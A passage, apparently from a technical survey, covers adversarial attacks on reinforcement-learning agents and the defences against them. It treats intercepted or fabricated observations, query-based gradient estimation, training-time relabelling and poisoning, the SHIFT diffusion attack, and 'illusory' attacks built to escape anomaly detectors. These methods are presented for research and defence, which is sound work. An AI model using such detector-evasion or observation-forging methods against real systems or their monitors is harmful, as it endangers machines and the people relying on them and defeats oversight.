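| Agent chooses an action | 0.4 ms | 0.93 ms | 0.93 ms |
| Fast gradient sign method, per decision | 1.3 ms | 2.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
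| Averaged gradient, once per episode | 5.3 s | 7.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Adding a ready-made perturbation | 0.027 ms | 0.027 ms | 0.027 ms |
| Computing UAP-S beforehand | 36 s | 42 s | 11 s |
| Computing UAP-O beforehand | 138 s | 138 s | 56 s |

The fast gradient sign method takes two to three times as long as the agent needs to choose an action. An earlier version of the paper therefore concluded that the method was too slow to use in real time. The final version instead compares the attacks' speed with the frame rate. The games ran at 60 frames per second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds, and the agents chose an action only every fourth frame. By that measure the fast gradient sign method is easily fast enough, and the obstacle for an interceptor is the frames already in the agent's memory.

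The time an attacker has to prepare a false frame depends on the attacker's position. An interceptor who controls the channel can hold back the real frame until the false one is ready, as long as the system tolerates the delay. An attacker who can only overwrite a frame after it arrives must finish before the agent uses it. This leaves so little time that a perturbation computed in advance may be the only option.

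Researchers disagree about whether the averaged-gradient attack can run in real time. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists it as fast enough, while Tekgul and colleagues rule it out because they had to freeze the game during the computation. An interceptor with its own copy of the network could probably do the averaging while the game continued. The computation takes 5.3 seconds, so the interceptor would miss about the first 80 decisions, or roughly 6% of a full game of Pong.

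### Listening in place of knowing

An adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another network that learned a similar task. An attacker without the victim's parameters can therefore train a stand-in and use it to compute the false frames. The stand-in is usually another agent trained in the same environment, but the attacker may not have access to that environment. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) studied what an attacker could do by eavesdropping alone.

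Their attacker can always read and alter the frames. In some cases it can also observe the agent's actions, its rewards, or both. They trained three kinds of stand-in.

- The psychic uses only the frames and learns to predict the next one. In Breakout, the next frame shows where the agent moved its paddle, so a network that predicts it has to learn something about the agent's policy.
- The assessor also uses the rewards and learns to predict how much the agent will earn from a given state.
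- The imitator uses the actions instead and learns to predict what the agent will do.

Before the tests, Inkawhich and colleagues trained the victim agents to cope with random noise. Ordinary Atari agents often fail under small random changes, and those failures would have made the stand-ins look better than they were.

The imitator worked best. On four Atari games, its false frames did about as much harm as those from a second agent trained in the victim's own environment. The assessor generally needed larger changes to the frames to have the same effect. The psychic was usually the weakest, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched the imitator. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout being predictable. The other games contain things the agent doesn't control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, and the psychic has to predict these too.

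The imitator's success matters more in practice than the assessor's. A trained agent no longer uses rewards, so a deployed system may not transmit any. Actions are harder to hide, since anyone near a robot can watch it move.

An attacker who overhears both actions and rewards can also time its injections. Lin and colleagues' timing rule needs the victim's network or a close substitute, but Inkawhich and colleagues used predictions instead. For each possible action, a version of the psychic predicts the next frame, and the assessor estimates its value. If the values differ enough, the choice of action matters, so the attacker injects a false frame. This did much more harm than injecting at random times, but less than Lin's rule using a second agent trained in the same environment.

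Inkawhich and colleagues also found that, when the attacker computed the false frame on a stand-in, improving it in many small steps did less harm than a single step. They suggest that repeated steps tailor the frame too closely to the stand-in, so it no longer works on the victim.

The eavesdropper needs a lot of recorded play. The training program collected 100,000 examples, went through them 30 times in batches of 64, then collected a new set, continuing for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If each iteration is one batch, this comes to about 5.3 million recorded decisions, or roughly four days of continuous play at 15 decisions per second. The attacks also alter the whole stack of frames, so an interceptor would have to adapt them to alter only the newest frame.

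Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera pictures over a wireless network to a server, which sends back commands on a separate channel. Encryption might hide the commands from an eavesdropper. But their attacker must also be able to replace the pictures, which eavesdropping alone does not allow.

The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, the 2026 work on robot controllers, starts from recordings of the task, which may even come from a different controller. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker listens to learn the environment instead of the policy. It counts how often each state and action led to each next state, and uses these frequencies to generate false states. For state-action pairs it has never seen, it treats every next state as equally likely.

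This method's weakness is that the attacker sees only what the agent chooses to do. In the corridor, a trained robot always moves right from cell 2, so the attacker would never see what happens when it moves left. The attacker's model would then give a left move from cell 2 the same chance of ending in cell 4 as in cell 1.

### Asking the agent

An attacker can also learn about a network by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Pan and colleagues estimate the gradient this way. For each pixel *i*, the attacker tries the image with that pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker, and computes

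[L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where *L* measures how far the victim is from taking the action the attacker wants, δ is the size of the test change, and *eᵢ* picks out pixel *i*. An image of 84 × 84 pixels needs two queries per pixel, or 14,112 in all. Applied to a stack of four frames, the method would need 56,448, so restricting the attack to the newest frame also saves queries.

Pan and colleagues reduce the number further by starting with a random sample of pixels. Where the gradient is large, they test the neighbouring pixels next, because pixels that matter tend to be close together. They tried this method on an agent that drives a car in the TORCS simulator. The table gives the agent's total reward over 500 frames with a bound of 0.05.

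| Attack on every frame | Queries per image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571 |
| White-box fast gradient sign method | – | 6 |
| All pixels tested | 14,112 | 12 |
| Sampling, 10 rounds | 1,233 | 221 |
| Sampling, 20 rounds | 2,042 | 90 |
| Sampling, 40 rounds | 3,513 | 43 |

Even 1,233 queries would take about half a second at 0.4 milliseconds each, though testing many images at once could be faster. Pan and colleagues therefore combined the queries with the averaged-gradient attack. They chose, from the first 60 frames, the 12 in which the actions' Q-values differed most, estimated the gradient for these with up to about 6,000 queries per frame, and added the resulting perturbation to all later frames. The attack needs about 71,000 queries to compute the perturbation and none afterwards. It reduced the car's reward to 29.

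The choice of frames made a large difference. With every pixel tested, a perturbation from the 12 frames with the widest spread of Q-values reduced the reward to 30, while one from the 12 frames with the narrowest spread left it at 303. The combined attack was less reliable on other tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, it had no effect at a bound of 0.005 but reduced the reward from 8,257 to 1,498 at 0.01.

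Pan and colleagues describe an attacker who can query the model because the developer ships a copy to customers or runs it as an online service. An interceptor could hardly query the running agent instead, because each query would be a false observation that the agent acts on, changing the state of the environment. Being able to query the model without these effects therefore amounts to having a private copy of the agent. An attacker with such a copy might be able to extract the parameters and use a white-box attack.

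The same objection applies to adversaries that learn by practising on the victim. Tekgul and colleagues assume that their attacker can neither reset the environment nor return to an earlier state. An interceptor on a live system has the same limits.

Pan and colleagues also tested false frames computed on a second agent trained in the same environment, which requires no queries to the victim. In Pong, these frames did as much harm as those computed on the victim. In tests by He and colleagues, however, such frames barely affected the victims. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' attacker knows the victim's training algorithm and uses it to train the second agent, whereas He and colleagues averaged over victims trained with four different algorithms.

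### Attackers present while the agent learns

An agent that is still learning has no finished policy for the attacker to know, but it learns from whatever comes through the channel. In the 2017 attack by Behzadan and Munir, the attacker trained a replica of the victim's network and used it to alter each state. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) describes an attack that needs much less. Before training starts, the interceptor draws a random relabelling of the states. In the corridor, for example, it might report cell 0 as 3, cell 1 as 0, and so on, giving each cell a different label. The five cells can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. The interceptor applies the same relabelling to every observation throughout training and doesn't need to know how the environment works.

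While the relabelling continues, the robot can learn to dock perfectly well, because consistent labels work as well as true ones. The harm appears when the relabelling stops and the robot, now receiving its true position, applies rules it learned for other cells.

The attacker must draw the relabelling at random, because a victim that knew a fixed relabelling could reverse it. Lu and colleagues assume that the victim knows the attacker's method but not the result of the draw. Their example has three states and therefore six relabellings, so the victim initially considers six versions of the environment equally likely, differing only in which state has which label. Whatever transitions the victim sees, all six remain equally likely, and its best guess is wrong five times out of six. If each version has a different best policy and the victim loses at least *m* by using a wrong one, its average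 loss is at least 5*m*/6 under any defence based on the observed transitions.

"Invincible" is too strong a word for the attack in this example, because the interceptor relabels the states but lets the true rewards through. The rewards range from 1.0 to 1.3 in one state, 2.0 to 2.3 in another and 3.0 to 3.3 in the last, so a victim that knew these ranges could work out the true state from each reward and undo the relabelling. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to falsify the rewards.

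For states made of continuous readings, Lu and colleagues add a constant error to every observation. In the pole-balancing task, they raised all four readings by 0.3, lowered them all by 0.3, or left them unchanged, with equal probability. A shift of 0.3 radians in the pole's angle is about 17 degrees. The standard version of the task ends an episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, so many of the false readings would show a pole already past that limit.

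The interceptor must also alter observations for the whole of training. In the attack from *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, interventions become rarer as the agent learns. This attacker leaves the observations alone and controls the actions and rewards to teach the agent a target policy. It intervenes only when the agent picks an action that differs from the target policy's. It then sends the target action to the environment instead and reports a reward of zero, the lowest possible.

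The agent sees no reward whenever it departs from the target policy, so it departs less and less often. For learning algorithms that perform well under normal conditions, the number of interventions grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Like the relabelling attack, this one requires no knowledge of the environment's probabilities or rewards, but the attacker needs write access to two other channels.

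### The access each attack needs

The table compares these attacks with Huang and colleagues' use of the fast gradient sign method and with Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary. None of the methods gives the attacker the write access listed in the third column.

| Attack | Reads during the attack | Writes | Needs beforehand | Work during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method on the whole stack (Huang and colleagues) | Every frame | All four frames, three of them in the agent's memory | The victim's parameters | 1.3–2.1 ms per decision |
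| Learned adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | Every state | Every observation | Many practice runs against the victim | One pass through the attacker's network |
| One mask per action (Hussenot and colleagues) | Every frame | The newest frame | The victim's parameters, 50 recorded episodes | One pass through the attacker's policy, one addition |
| UAP-O (Tekgul and colleagues) | Nothing | The newest frame | The victim's parameters, one recorded episode | 0.027 ms per decision |
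| Imitator (Inkawhich and colleagues) | Every frame | The whole stack | Millions of overheard frames and actions | One gradient on the stand-in |
| Gradient from queries (Pan and colleagues) | Every frame | Every frame | A copy of the agent to query | Up to 14,112 queries per image |
| Reused gradient from queries (Pan and colleagues) | The first 60 frames | All later frames | A copy of the agent to query | About 71,000 queries, once |
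| Random relabelling in training (Lu and colleagues) | Every observation | Every observation | A list of the possible states | Looking up one label |
| False actions and rewards in training (*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks*) | States and actions | Actions and rewards, when the agent departs from the target | A target policy | Comparing two actions |

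## Agents hardened against small changes, and attacks that change the scene, 2020 onwards

A developer who can't stop an attacker from altering an agent's observations can try to build an agent that acts well despite the changes. From 2020, researchers developed several ways to do this, nearly all of which assumed a known limit on how far a false state could differ from the true one. Some of the resulting agents performed almost as well as usual under attacks that made ordinary agents fail. In 2025, an attack that wasn't confined to this limit defeated these agents by hiding objects in the images they received and adding objects that weren't there.

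### Preparing an agent for false observations

The interceptor can do no harm if no permitted false state changes the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a training method in 2020 that adds a penalty whenever a false state within the bound could make another action look better than the agent's best one. An image has too many such states for a program to check them all, so SA-DQN, the version for deep Q-networks, passes a range of values for each input through the network and computes limits on the output.

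These limits can be much too wide. Suppose two units in the network both copy the same input, which is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Sun and Zheng think such loose limits help explain why the method fails at large bounds. In their tests on Pong, SA-DQN scored a perfect 21 under a gradient attack with a bound of 1/255, but −20.8 with a bound of 15/255.

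Developers can also train the agent against a learned attacker. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker. Training this way is slow. According to Sun and colleagues, two later methods that use game theory need more than 20 hours even for simulated robots with small states. Luu and colleagues warn that training a physical machine under attack could make it behave dangerously. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that errors build up over an episode, so a very strong attacker can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while a weak one adds little robustness.

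Luu and colleagues clean the observation before the policy receives it. They show that, for a smooth policy, the loss from the best attack is at most a constant times the largest distance between the cleaned true state and the cleaned false one. Rounding to whole numbers can reduce this distance to zero, since a true reading of 2.1 and a false one of 2.3 both become 2. It can also magnify a small change, as when 2.4 and 2.6 become 2 and 3. Another option is to train a network to reconstruct the original state from an altered one.

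### Acting on the worst case that fits the history

Sun and Zheng's method of 2024, belief-based pessimistic Q-learning, also uses the agent's memory. The agent keeps a belief, written M, which is the set of true states that fit everything it has observed and done. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation and removes from M every state that lies further than ε from it.
2. For each action, it looks up the Q-value in every state still in M and keeps the lowest.
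3. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest, or max over *a* of min over *m* in M of Q(m, a).
4. It replaces each state in M with the states that this action could lead to.

If the interceptor stays within the bound and the agent knows how its environment works, M always contains the true state.

Take the robot in the corridor, with stairs at cell 0 and a dock at cell 3. Suppose docking earns 10 points, falling costs 10, each move costs 1, and the robot can only move left or right. Its Q-values for undisturbed play are:

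| True cell | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |

The robot is in cell 2, and the interceptor, who may misreport by up to three cells, reports 4. This report sent the original robot toward the stairs. The cautious robot works out that it could be in cell 1, 2 or 4, since in cell 3 it would already have docked. It could lose 11 points by moving left but would earn at least 8 by moving right, so it moves right and docks. No permitted report can send this robot down the stairs, because whenever it is in cell 1, it counts cell 1 among its possible positions.

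Caution slows the robot when there is no attacker. If the robot starts in cell 4 and receives the correct observation, 4, the same reasoning makes it move right, into the end wall. After doing this twice, it can rule out cells 1 and 2, since from either it would have docked by now. It then moves left and docks, after three moves instead of one.

The full method applies the same caution during training, when the agent has access to true states. A simulated attacker chooses the false states, and the program moves Q(s, a) toward

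r + γ · max over *a′* of min over *m* in M of Q(m, a′),

where M is now the belief at the next step. Sun and Zheng prove that, in a simplified version of the method, the agent's values eventually fall short of the best possible values without an attacker by at most

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · 2εγ · (l_r + l_p · |S| · R_max/(1 − γ)).

Here l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change between neighbouring states, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward. The bound shrinks as ε does, but its first factor is 190 at γ = 0.9 and it grows with |S|, so it is of little use for large tasks.

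A program can't list every screen a game might show, so Sun and Zheng used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. After training on clean frames, the model can turn an altered frame back into something the game might have displayed. The agent, DP-DQN, makes several cleaned versions of each frame and uses them as its belief.

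The table gives average scores without an attack and under PA-AD, the director-and-actor attack, at a bound of 15/255. WocaR-DQN is another 2022 defence, whose training includes an estimate of the worst possible return.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, PA-AD | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 | 34 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −20 | 30 | 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | −21 | 31 | 22 |
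| DP-DQN | 20 | 19 | 29 | 29 |

WocaR-DQN's 22 points in Freeway are less impressive than they look, because under large changes the agent moved forward whatever was on the screen, which earns about 21 points. In the 12-step version of Freeway used in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, the best play from the usual start also required no observations, so the experiment had to begin from one of two random positions to give the attacker anything to exploit.

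Sun and Zheng also tested the parts of their method separately. In Pong, under PA-AD, the worst-case rule alone scored −21, removing the noise alone scored 18.8, and the combination scored 19.3, so nearly all the protection came from removing the noise. In a grid world with continuous positions, under a gradient attack, the worst-case rule alone scored −71, the belief alone scored 46, and the combination scored 176, so the agent needed both there.

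### Whether the training or the rule protects the agent

The worst-case rule slows every decision. If cautious training had already made the Q-values robust, a developer could drop the rule after training. Venkatesh and colleagues later tested this with PB-GT, a method that gathers experience under attack using the worst-case rule but learns ordinary Q-values from that experience. They ran the Q-values from both methods with the ordinary rule and with the worst-case rule.

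The table gives returns on their five-by-five grid, averaged over 500 training runs. The last column is the average of each run's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attacker.

| Q-values | Rule for acting | No attacker | Attackers trained against this combination | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
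| Pessimistic | Highest value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Highest value | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from the rule. Switching to it raised the lowest return in 90% of runs with pessimistic Q-values and in 76% of runs with PB-GT's Q-values. Pessimistic training added a smaller gain, and training under attack with ordinary learning added very little.

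But the cautious agent did worse with no attacker (−687) than the ordinary agent did under attack (−612). Its belief usually still included three or four cells, and on such a small grid one of them was often close to the bomb. In about 70% of episodes without an attacker, it failed to finish within 1,000 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for this map.

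Attackers that could read the agent's belief lowered the full method's return to −435, while those that could not lowered it only to −159.

Caution lowered scores less in their other tasks. When they added the worst-case rule to an ordinary pole-balancing agent without retraining it, the agent kept its perfect score of 500 under random noise and under an attack that searches at random for harmful false states. With the ordinary rule, the same agent averaged 291 under the noise and 300 under the attack. But the protection weakened quickly beyond the bound of 0.05. In a smaller test with two agents, the worst attack on the pole's sensors cut the protected agents' score to 140 at a bound of 0.10 and to 9 at 0.15. The belief also depended on the exact equations of motion, which the designer of a real machine may not have. Decisions took about 34 times as long as usual, but still only 1.1 milliseconds.

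Memory can also help the attacker. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria* computes the best play for both sides. In its Freeway test, the agent's value was 0.857 with no attacker, about 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. But in a small two-step game, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could adapt its reports to what the agent had already done. The paper also proves that in some environments no policy, even one with memory, is best from every starting state. A developer may therefore have to decide which starting states matter most before training a robust agent.

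### What noise leaves in the picture

In 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that defences for image-based agents had succeeded largely because the attacks were weak. Changing every pixel of a driving scene by up to 15/255 makes the picture visibly grainy but doesn't move the pedestrians. The agent still has the information it needs, and a model trained on clean frames can remove the grain.

Their measurements support this. In Freeway, three attacks with a bound of 15/255 changed DP-DQN's action at only 3% to 10% of steps and left its score at about 29, roughly what it earns with no attacker. Exceeding the bound does not guarantee a large drop in score either. Rotating the picture by one degree changed the agent's action at 27% of steps, but the score fell only to 27. A rotated screen can still show what the agent needs, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle in Pong.

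The criticism applies less to agents that observe only a few numbers. A position that is off by one cell still looks like an ordinary position, with no noise to filter out, so a change within a small bound can completely alter what the agent's observation means. Sun and Zheng suspect that this is why SA-DQN did so badly in their grid world. Their own agent's success there can't be explained by attackers that only added noise.

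### How SHIFT makes a false frame

Sun and colleagues built an attack called SHIFT to support their argument. It uses a diffusion model for the opposite purpose. The attacker first records clean play by its own agent and trains the model to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The attacker also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learned only from clean frames, it rebuilds unrealistic ones badly.

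To make a false frame, the interceptor does the following:

1. It starts from random noise and gives the diffusion model a recent history to continue.
2. At each of five denoising steps, it adjusts the picture to lower Q(s, π(s~)), the value in the true state *s* of the action that the victim would take on the false frame *s~*.
3. It also adjusts the picture to reduce the autoencoder's error, which keeps it realistic.
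4. It delivers the finished frame.

The two versions of SHIFT differ in the history they continue. SHIFT-O continues the true history, so the false frame stays close to the real scene except for details that affect the decision. In a driving simulator, SHIFT-O removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing ahead of the car. In Freeway, it added a car to make the player hold back.

SHIFT-I uses the history that the victim received, including earlier false frames, but leaves out the last action so that the model is less constrained in what it generates next. The false frames lead the victim along an imagined trajectory. In the driving simulator, they showed the car past the crossing when the real car had not yet reached it.

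Each version has a weakness. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames may look odd to an agent that remembers the first frame. SHIFT-I's frames are consistent with the agent's history, but they can drift so far from reality that a single true frame would expose the deception. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning of the scene, fits the history and stays close to reality.

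SHIFT requires nearly complete access: the clean environment to train the diffusion model, the victim's policy and Q-values to steer it, and the true state at every step. Sun and colleagues also used their knowledge of the defences to set the steering strength separately for different defences. They call the attack "policy-agnostic" because one diffusion model works against any victim in the same environment, but the attacker still has to know each victim's policy to steer it.

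A false frame takes about 0.2 seconds to generate on a desktop graphics card, ten times as long as the other attacks take. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. But an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions per second has only 0.067 seconds for each, so the interceptor would have to slow the game down.

### SHIFT against each defence

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT against the defences SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN, DP-DQN, CAR-DQN and DMBP. CAR-DQN trains the network to reduce its largest errors, and DMBP uses a diffusion model to recover the true state from recent observations. They report average scores over ten episodes for attacks on every step and for attacks on a quarter of the steps. With no attacker, an undefended agent scores 21 in Pong, 34 in Freeway, 75 in Doom and 40 in the driving simulator.

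Scores under SHIFT-O, which removes or adds objects:

| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Doom | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 27.6 | −375 / 62 | 5.4 / 6.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | −300 / −38 | 5.2 / 20.7 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | −335 / 61 | 0.9 / 20.7 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | 21.8 / 28.0 | −116 / 64 | 18.8 / 17.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | 22.0 / 31.0 | −185 / 65 | 20.8 / 22.8 |

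Scores under SHIFT-I, which builds an imagined trajectory and sends generated frames even between attacks:

| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Doom | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.4 / 19.6 | −337 / −31 | 3.7 / 8.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.8 | −310 / −289 | 5.1 / 7.5 |
| CAR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 15.0 / 17.2 | −336 / −20 | 0.6 / 3.9 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 10.6 / 7.4 | −303 / −252 | 4.8 / 10.5 |
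| DMBP | −20.6 / −20.2 | 19.2 / 14.6 | −302 / −256 | 6.2 / 9.4 |

No defence withstood SHIFT-I. DP-DQN, which had scored about 29 in Freeway under every bounded attack, fell to 7.4, below the roughly 21 it would have scored by always moving forward regardless of what it observed.

SHIFT-O was much weaker when it attacked only a quarter of the steps. DP-DQN scored 28 in Freeway, close to its normal score, and four of the five defended agents stayed above 60 in Doom. At this attack rate, Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences fits only the results in Pong and the driving simulator. The Doom averages are rough, because some agents' scores varied by about 200 points from one episode to the next.

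The tables don't include the defended agents' scores without an attack, so the defence itself may cause part of the shortfall. In a separate test that does include this comparison, a Pong agent trained with the PPO algorithm and protected by DMBP scored 21.0 with no attacker and 20.8 under a gradient attack with a bound of 1/255. SHIFT-O lowered its score to −12.3 when it attacked every step and to 1.6 when it attacked a quarter of them.

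### The case for robust training within the bound

Robust training still protects against attackers who can only make small changes and, as the pole-balancing results show, against faulty sensors and random noise. It may also stop an interceptor who controls the channel but lacks access to the clean environment or the victim's policy, since SHIFT needs both.

Some methods go further and certify a minimum return that no attack within the bound can undercut. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, work with agents that add random noise to each observation themselves. If an interceptor's changes are small compared with this noise, the policy receives nearly the same mix of inputs as before. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let ε limit the sum of all the interceptor's changes over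 the whole episode. The total variation distance between the two mixes is then at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average return can fall by at most this distance times the range of possible returns. At ε = 2σ, this already allows a loss of 68% of the range.

Li and colleagues used noise of σ = 0.05 in a spacecraft-landing task. Suppose an image-based agent used the same noise, and an interceptor erased a 20-pixel object by changing each pixel by half the brightness scale. The total change would be 10, or 200σ, and the guarantee would not rule anything out.

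Training an agent to be more cautious doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues found that some risk aversion in training generally raised the certified return, but too much lowered it again. If the bound were wide enough to include a missing pedestrian, a driver that plans for the worst case would have to treat every empty crossing as occupied. The agent on the five-by-five grid often failed to reach its goal even when the bound was only one cell.

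An interceptor that controls the channel can change observations by more than ε. Venkatesh and colleagues state that their results do not address attacks like SHIFT, which lie outside their threat model. SHIFT-O's frames in Freeway weaken the usual argument for the bound, which is that larger changes would be noticed. On a standard measure of structural similarity to the true frames, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.999, while frames with 15/255 noise scored 0.59 to 0.75.

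## Whether the agent can tell its observations are false, 2022 onwards

An agent receives its observations in order and has a record of what it did between them, so it can sometimes tell that they are false even when each one looks normal. If a car drives steadily forward, for example, the crossing ahead should not come nearer, jump back and come nearer again. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection to earlier attacks. Attackers usually keep to a perturbation bound or a step budget because they expect small or rare changes to go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues gave this reason in 2017 for attacking only a quarter of the steps, and in 2026 He and colleagues still measured stealth by running detectors on single frames.

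### False observations with the right frequencies

A history-consistent observation only has to be a plausible continuation of what came before. Franzmeyer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which false observations must also turn up as often as true ones would. Their definition uses the trajectory of an episode, which is its whole sequence of observations and actions. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of trajectories when nobody interferes, and P₁ the distribution under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

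KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(τ) · log [P₀(τ) / P₁(τ)],

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. A perfect illusory attack changes some of the observations and still keeps the divergence at zero.

No detector that works from the trajectory can do better than chance against such an attack, because the trajectories that trigger its alarm are equally common with and without the attacker. A detector that raises false alarms in 3% of normal episodes will therefore flag 3% of attacked ones, and collecting more episodes doesn't help.

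Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a task that lasts one step. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. An undisturbed agent earns 1 on average. An interceptor who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, and each report is an ordinary starting state. But over 90 episodes the agent would observe A about 60 times instead of the expected 30. To avoid this, the interceptor can report B whenever the true state is A, and report A in only half the episodes that start in B. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it expects. However, a third of the reports are now true, and the agent earns 1/6 on average instead of 0.

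In the relaxed version, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call an ε-illusory attack, the divergence can be above zero but must stay below a limit, ε. This ε limits the evidence of an attack rather than the size of a change. A standard inequality converts the limit into a maximum detection rate. At a divergence of 0.1 per episode, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 17% of attacked episodes. But ten independent episodes have a total divergence of 1, and a detector that judges them together could catch up to about 69% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The interceptor doesn't know how long the agent will collect evidence, so it can't be sure which limit is safe.

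### Replacing the whole episode

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues build the perfect attack out of a simulation:

1. The interceptor reads the true first state and delivers its mirror image. A pole that leans slightly to the right becomes one that leans slightly to the left. Episodes start with either lean equally often, so the false start is as likely as the true one.
2. The agent acts on the false observation.
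3. The interceptor reads the action and applies it to the false state in its own copy of the environment.
4. It delivers the resulting state, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

The agent balances a simulated pole while the real one falls over. The interceptor needs no rule for when to inject false observations, because every observation is false, and it reads the true state only once. It does need to see every action the agent takes, an accurate simulator, and no limit on how far it can alter observations, since the simulated pole's state soon diverges from the real one's. The interceptor also gives up control over the harm, because the real system receives commands meant for a different situation. Those commands are enough to ruin anything that falls over without constant correction.

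The relaxed attack is trained to lower the victim's reward, using two alternating updates. The first improves the attacker's policy, whose reward rises as the victim's falls and is reduced by a penalty for divergence. The second raises the weight of the penalty if the divergence is above its limit and lowers it if the divergence is below. The exact divergence is too hard to compute for long episodes, so the program uses a rough estimate from single samples. Training took about twice as long as it did for the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues.

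### Tests with automated detectors and people

In one set of tests, the detector was a small neural network trained on undisturbed play to predict the next observation from the last observation and action. It raised an alarm if a prediction was off by more than a threshold, which Franzmeyer and colleagues chose to give false alarms about 3% of the time. The table gives the victim's average return, followed by the share of episodes the detector flagged. The two learned attacks had a perturbation bound of 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal reading is 1.

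| Task | No attack | Learned adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 97.7% | −1,170 / 4.9% | −1,205 / 3.6% |
| Pole balancing | 500 / 3.1% | 9 / 99.7% | 9 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 97.1% | −179 / 4.7% | 6 / 3.3% |

In pole balancing, the illusory attack escaped detection while doing as much damage as the other learned attack. Both brought the pole down in about nine steps. On HalfCheetah it did much less damage, as the ordinary adversary made the robot run backwards, while the perfect illusory attack only stopped it from making progress.

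The low figure for the perfect illusory attack follows from the mathematics and would hold for any detector, as long as the simulator is exact. For the learned attack, the low figure shows only that this detector missed it, and the network had just two layers of ten units. In a later version of the paper, a stronger published detector also raised very few alarms, but Franzmeyer and colleagues had adjusted the limit on divergence to each detector's sensitivity. A defender who switched to a detector the attacker had not prepared for might do better.

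They also scored the attacks on the assumption that an alarm cancels the damage. At a smaller bound of 0.05, before alarms were counted, the ordinary adversary did 85% of the maximum harm on their scale and the learned illusory attack did 55%. About 95% of the ordinary adversary's episodes were flagged, which cut its score to roughly 4%, while the illusory attack kept nearly all of its 55%. This scoring assumes that the system can do something safe when the alarm goes off. If a pole falls in nine steps, an alarm at the fifth step is useful only if something else can catch the pole.

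Detection matters more when attackers can make larger changes, because robust policies then help less. Adding random noise to the observations, a common defence, improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the attacker's changes were bounded at 0.05, but by only 15% when they were bounded at 0.2.

In a separate test, ten graduate students watched a video of the normal pole or pendulum and then judged whether other videos showed the same system. They usually recognized the older attacks as suspicious. They were about as likely to accept videos of illusory attacks as videos of undisturbed episodes, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also watched short clips of unfamiliar systems, so the result is weak evidence about operators who have worked with a machine for years.

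### What switching on and off leaves behind

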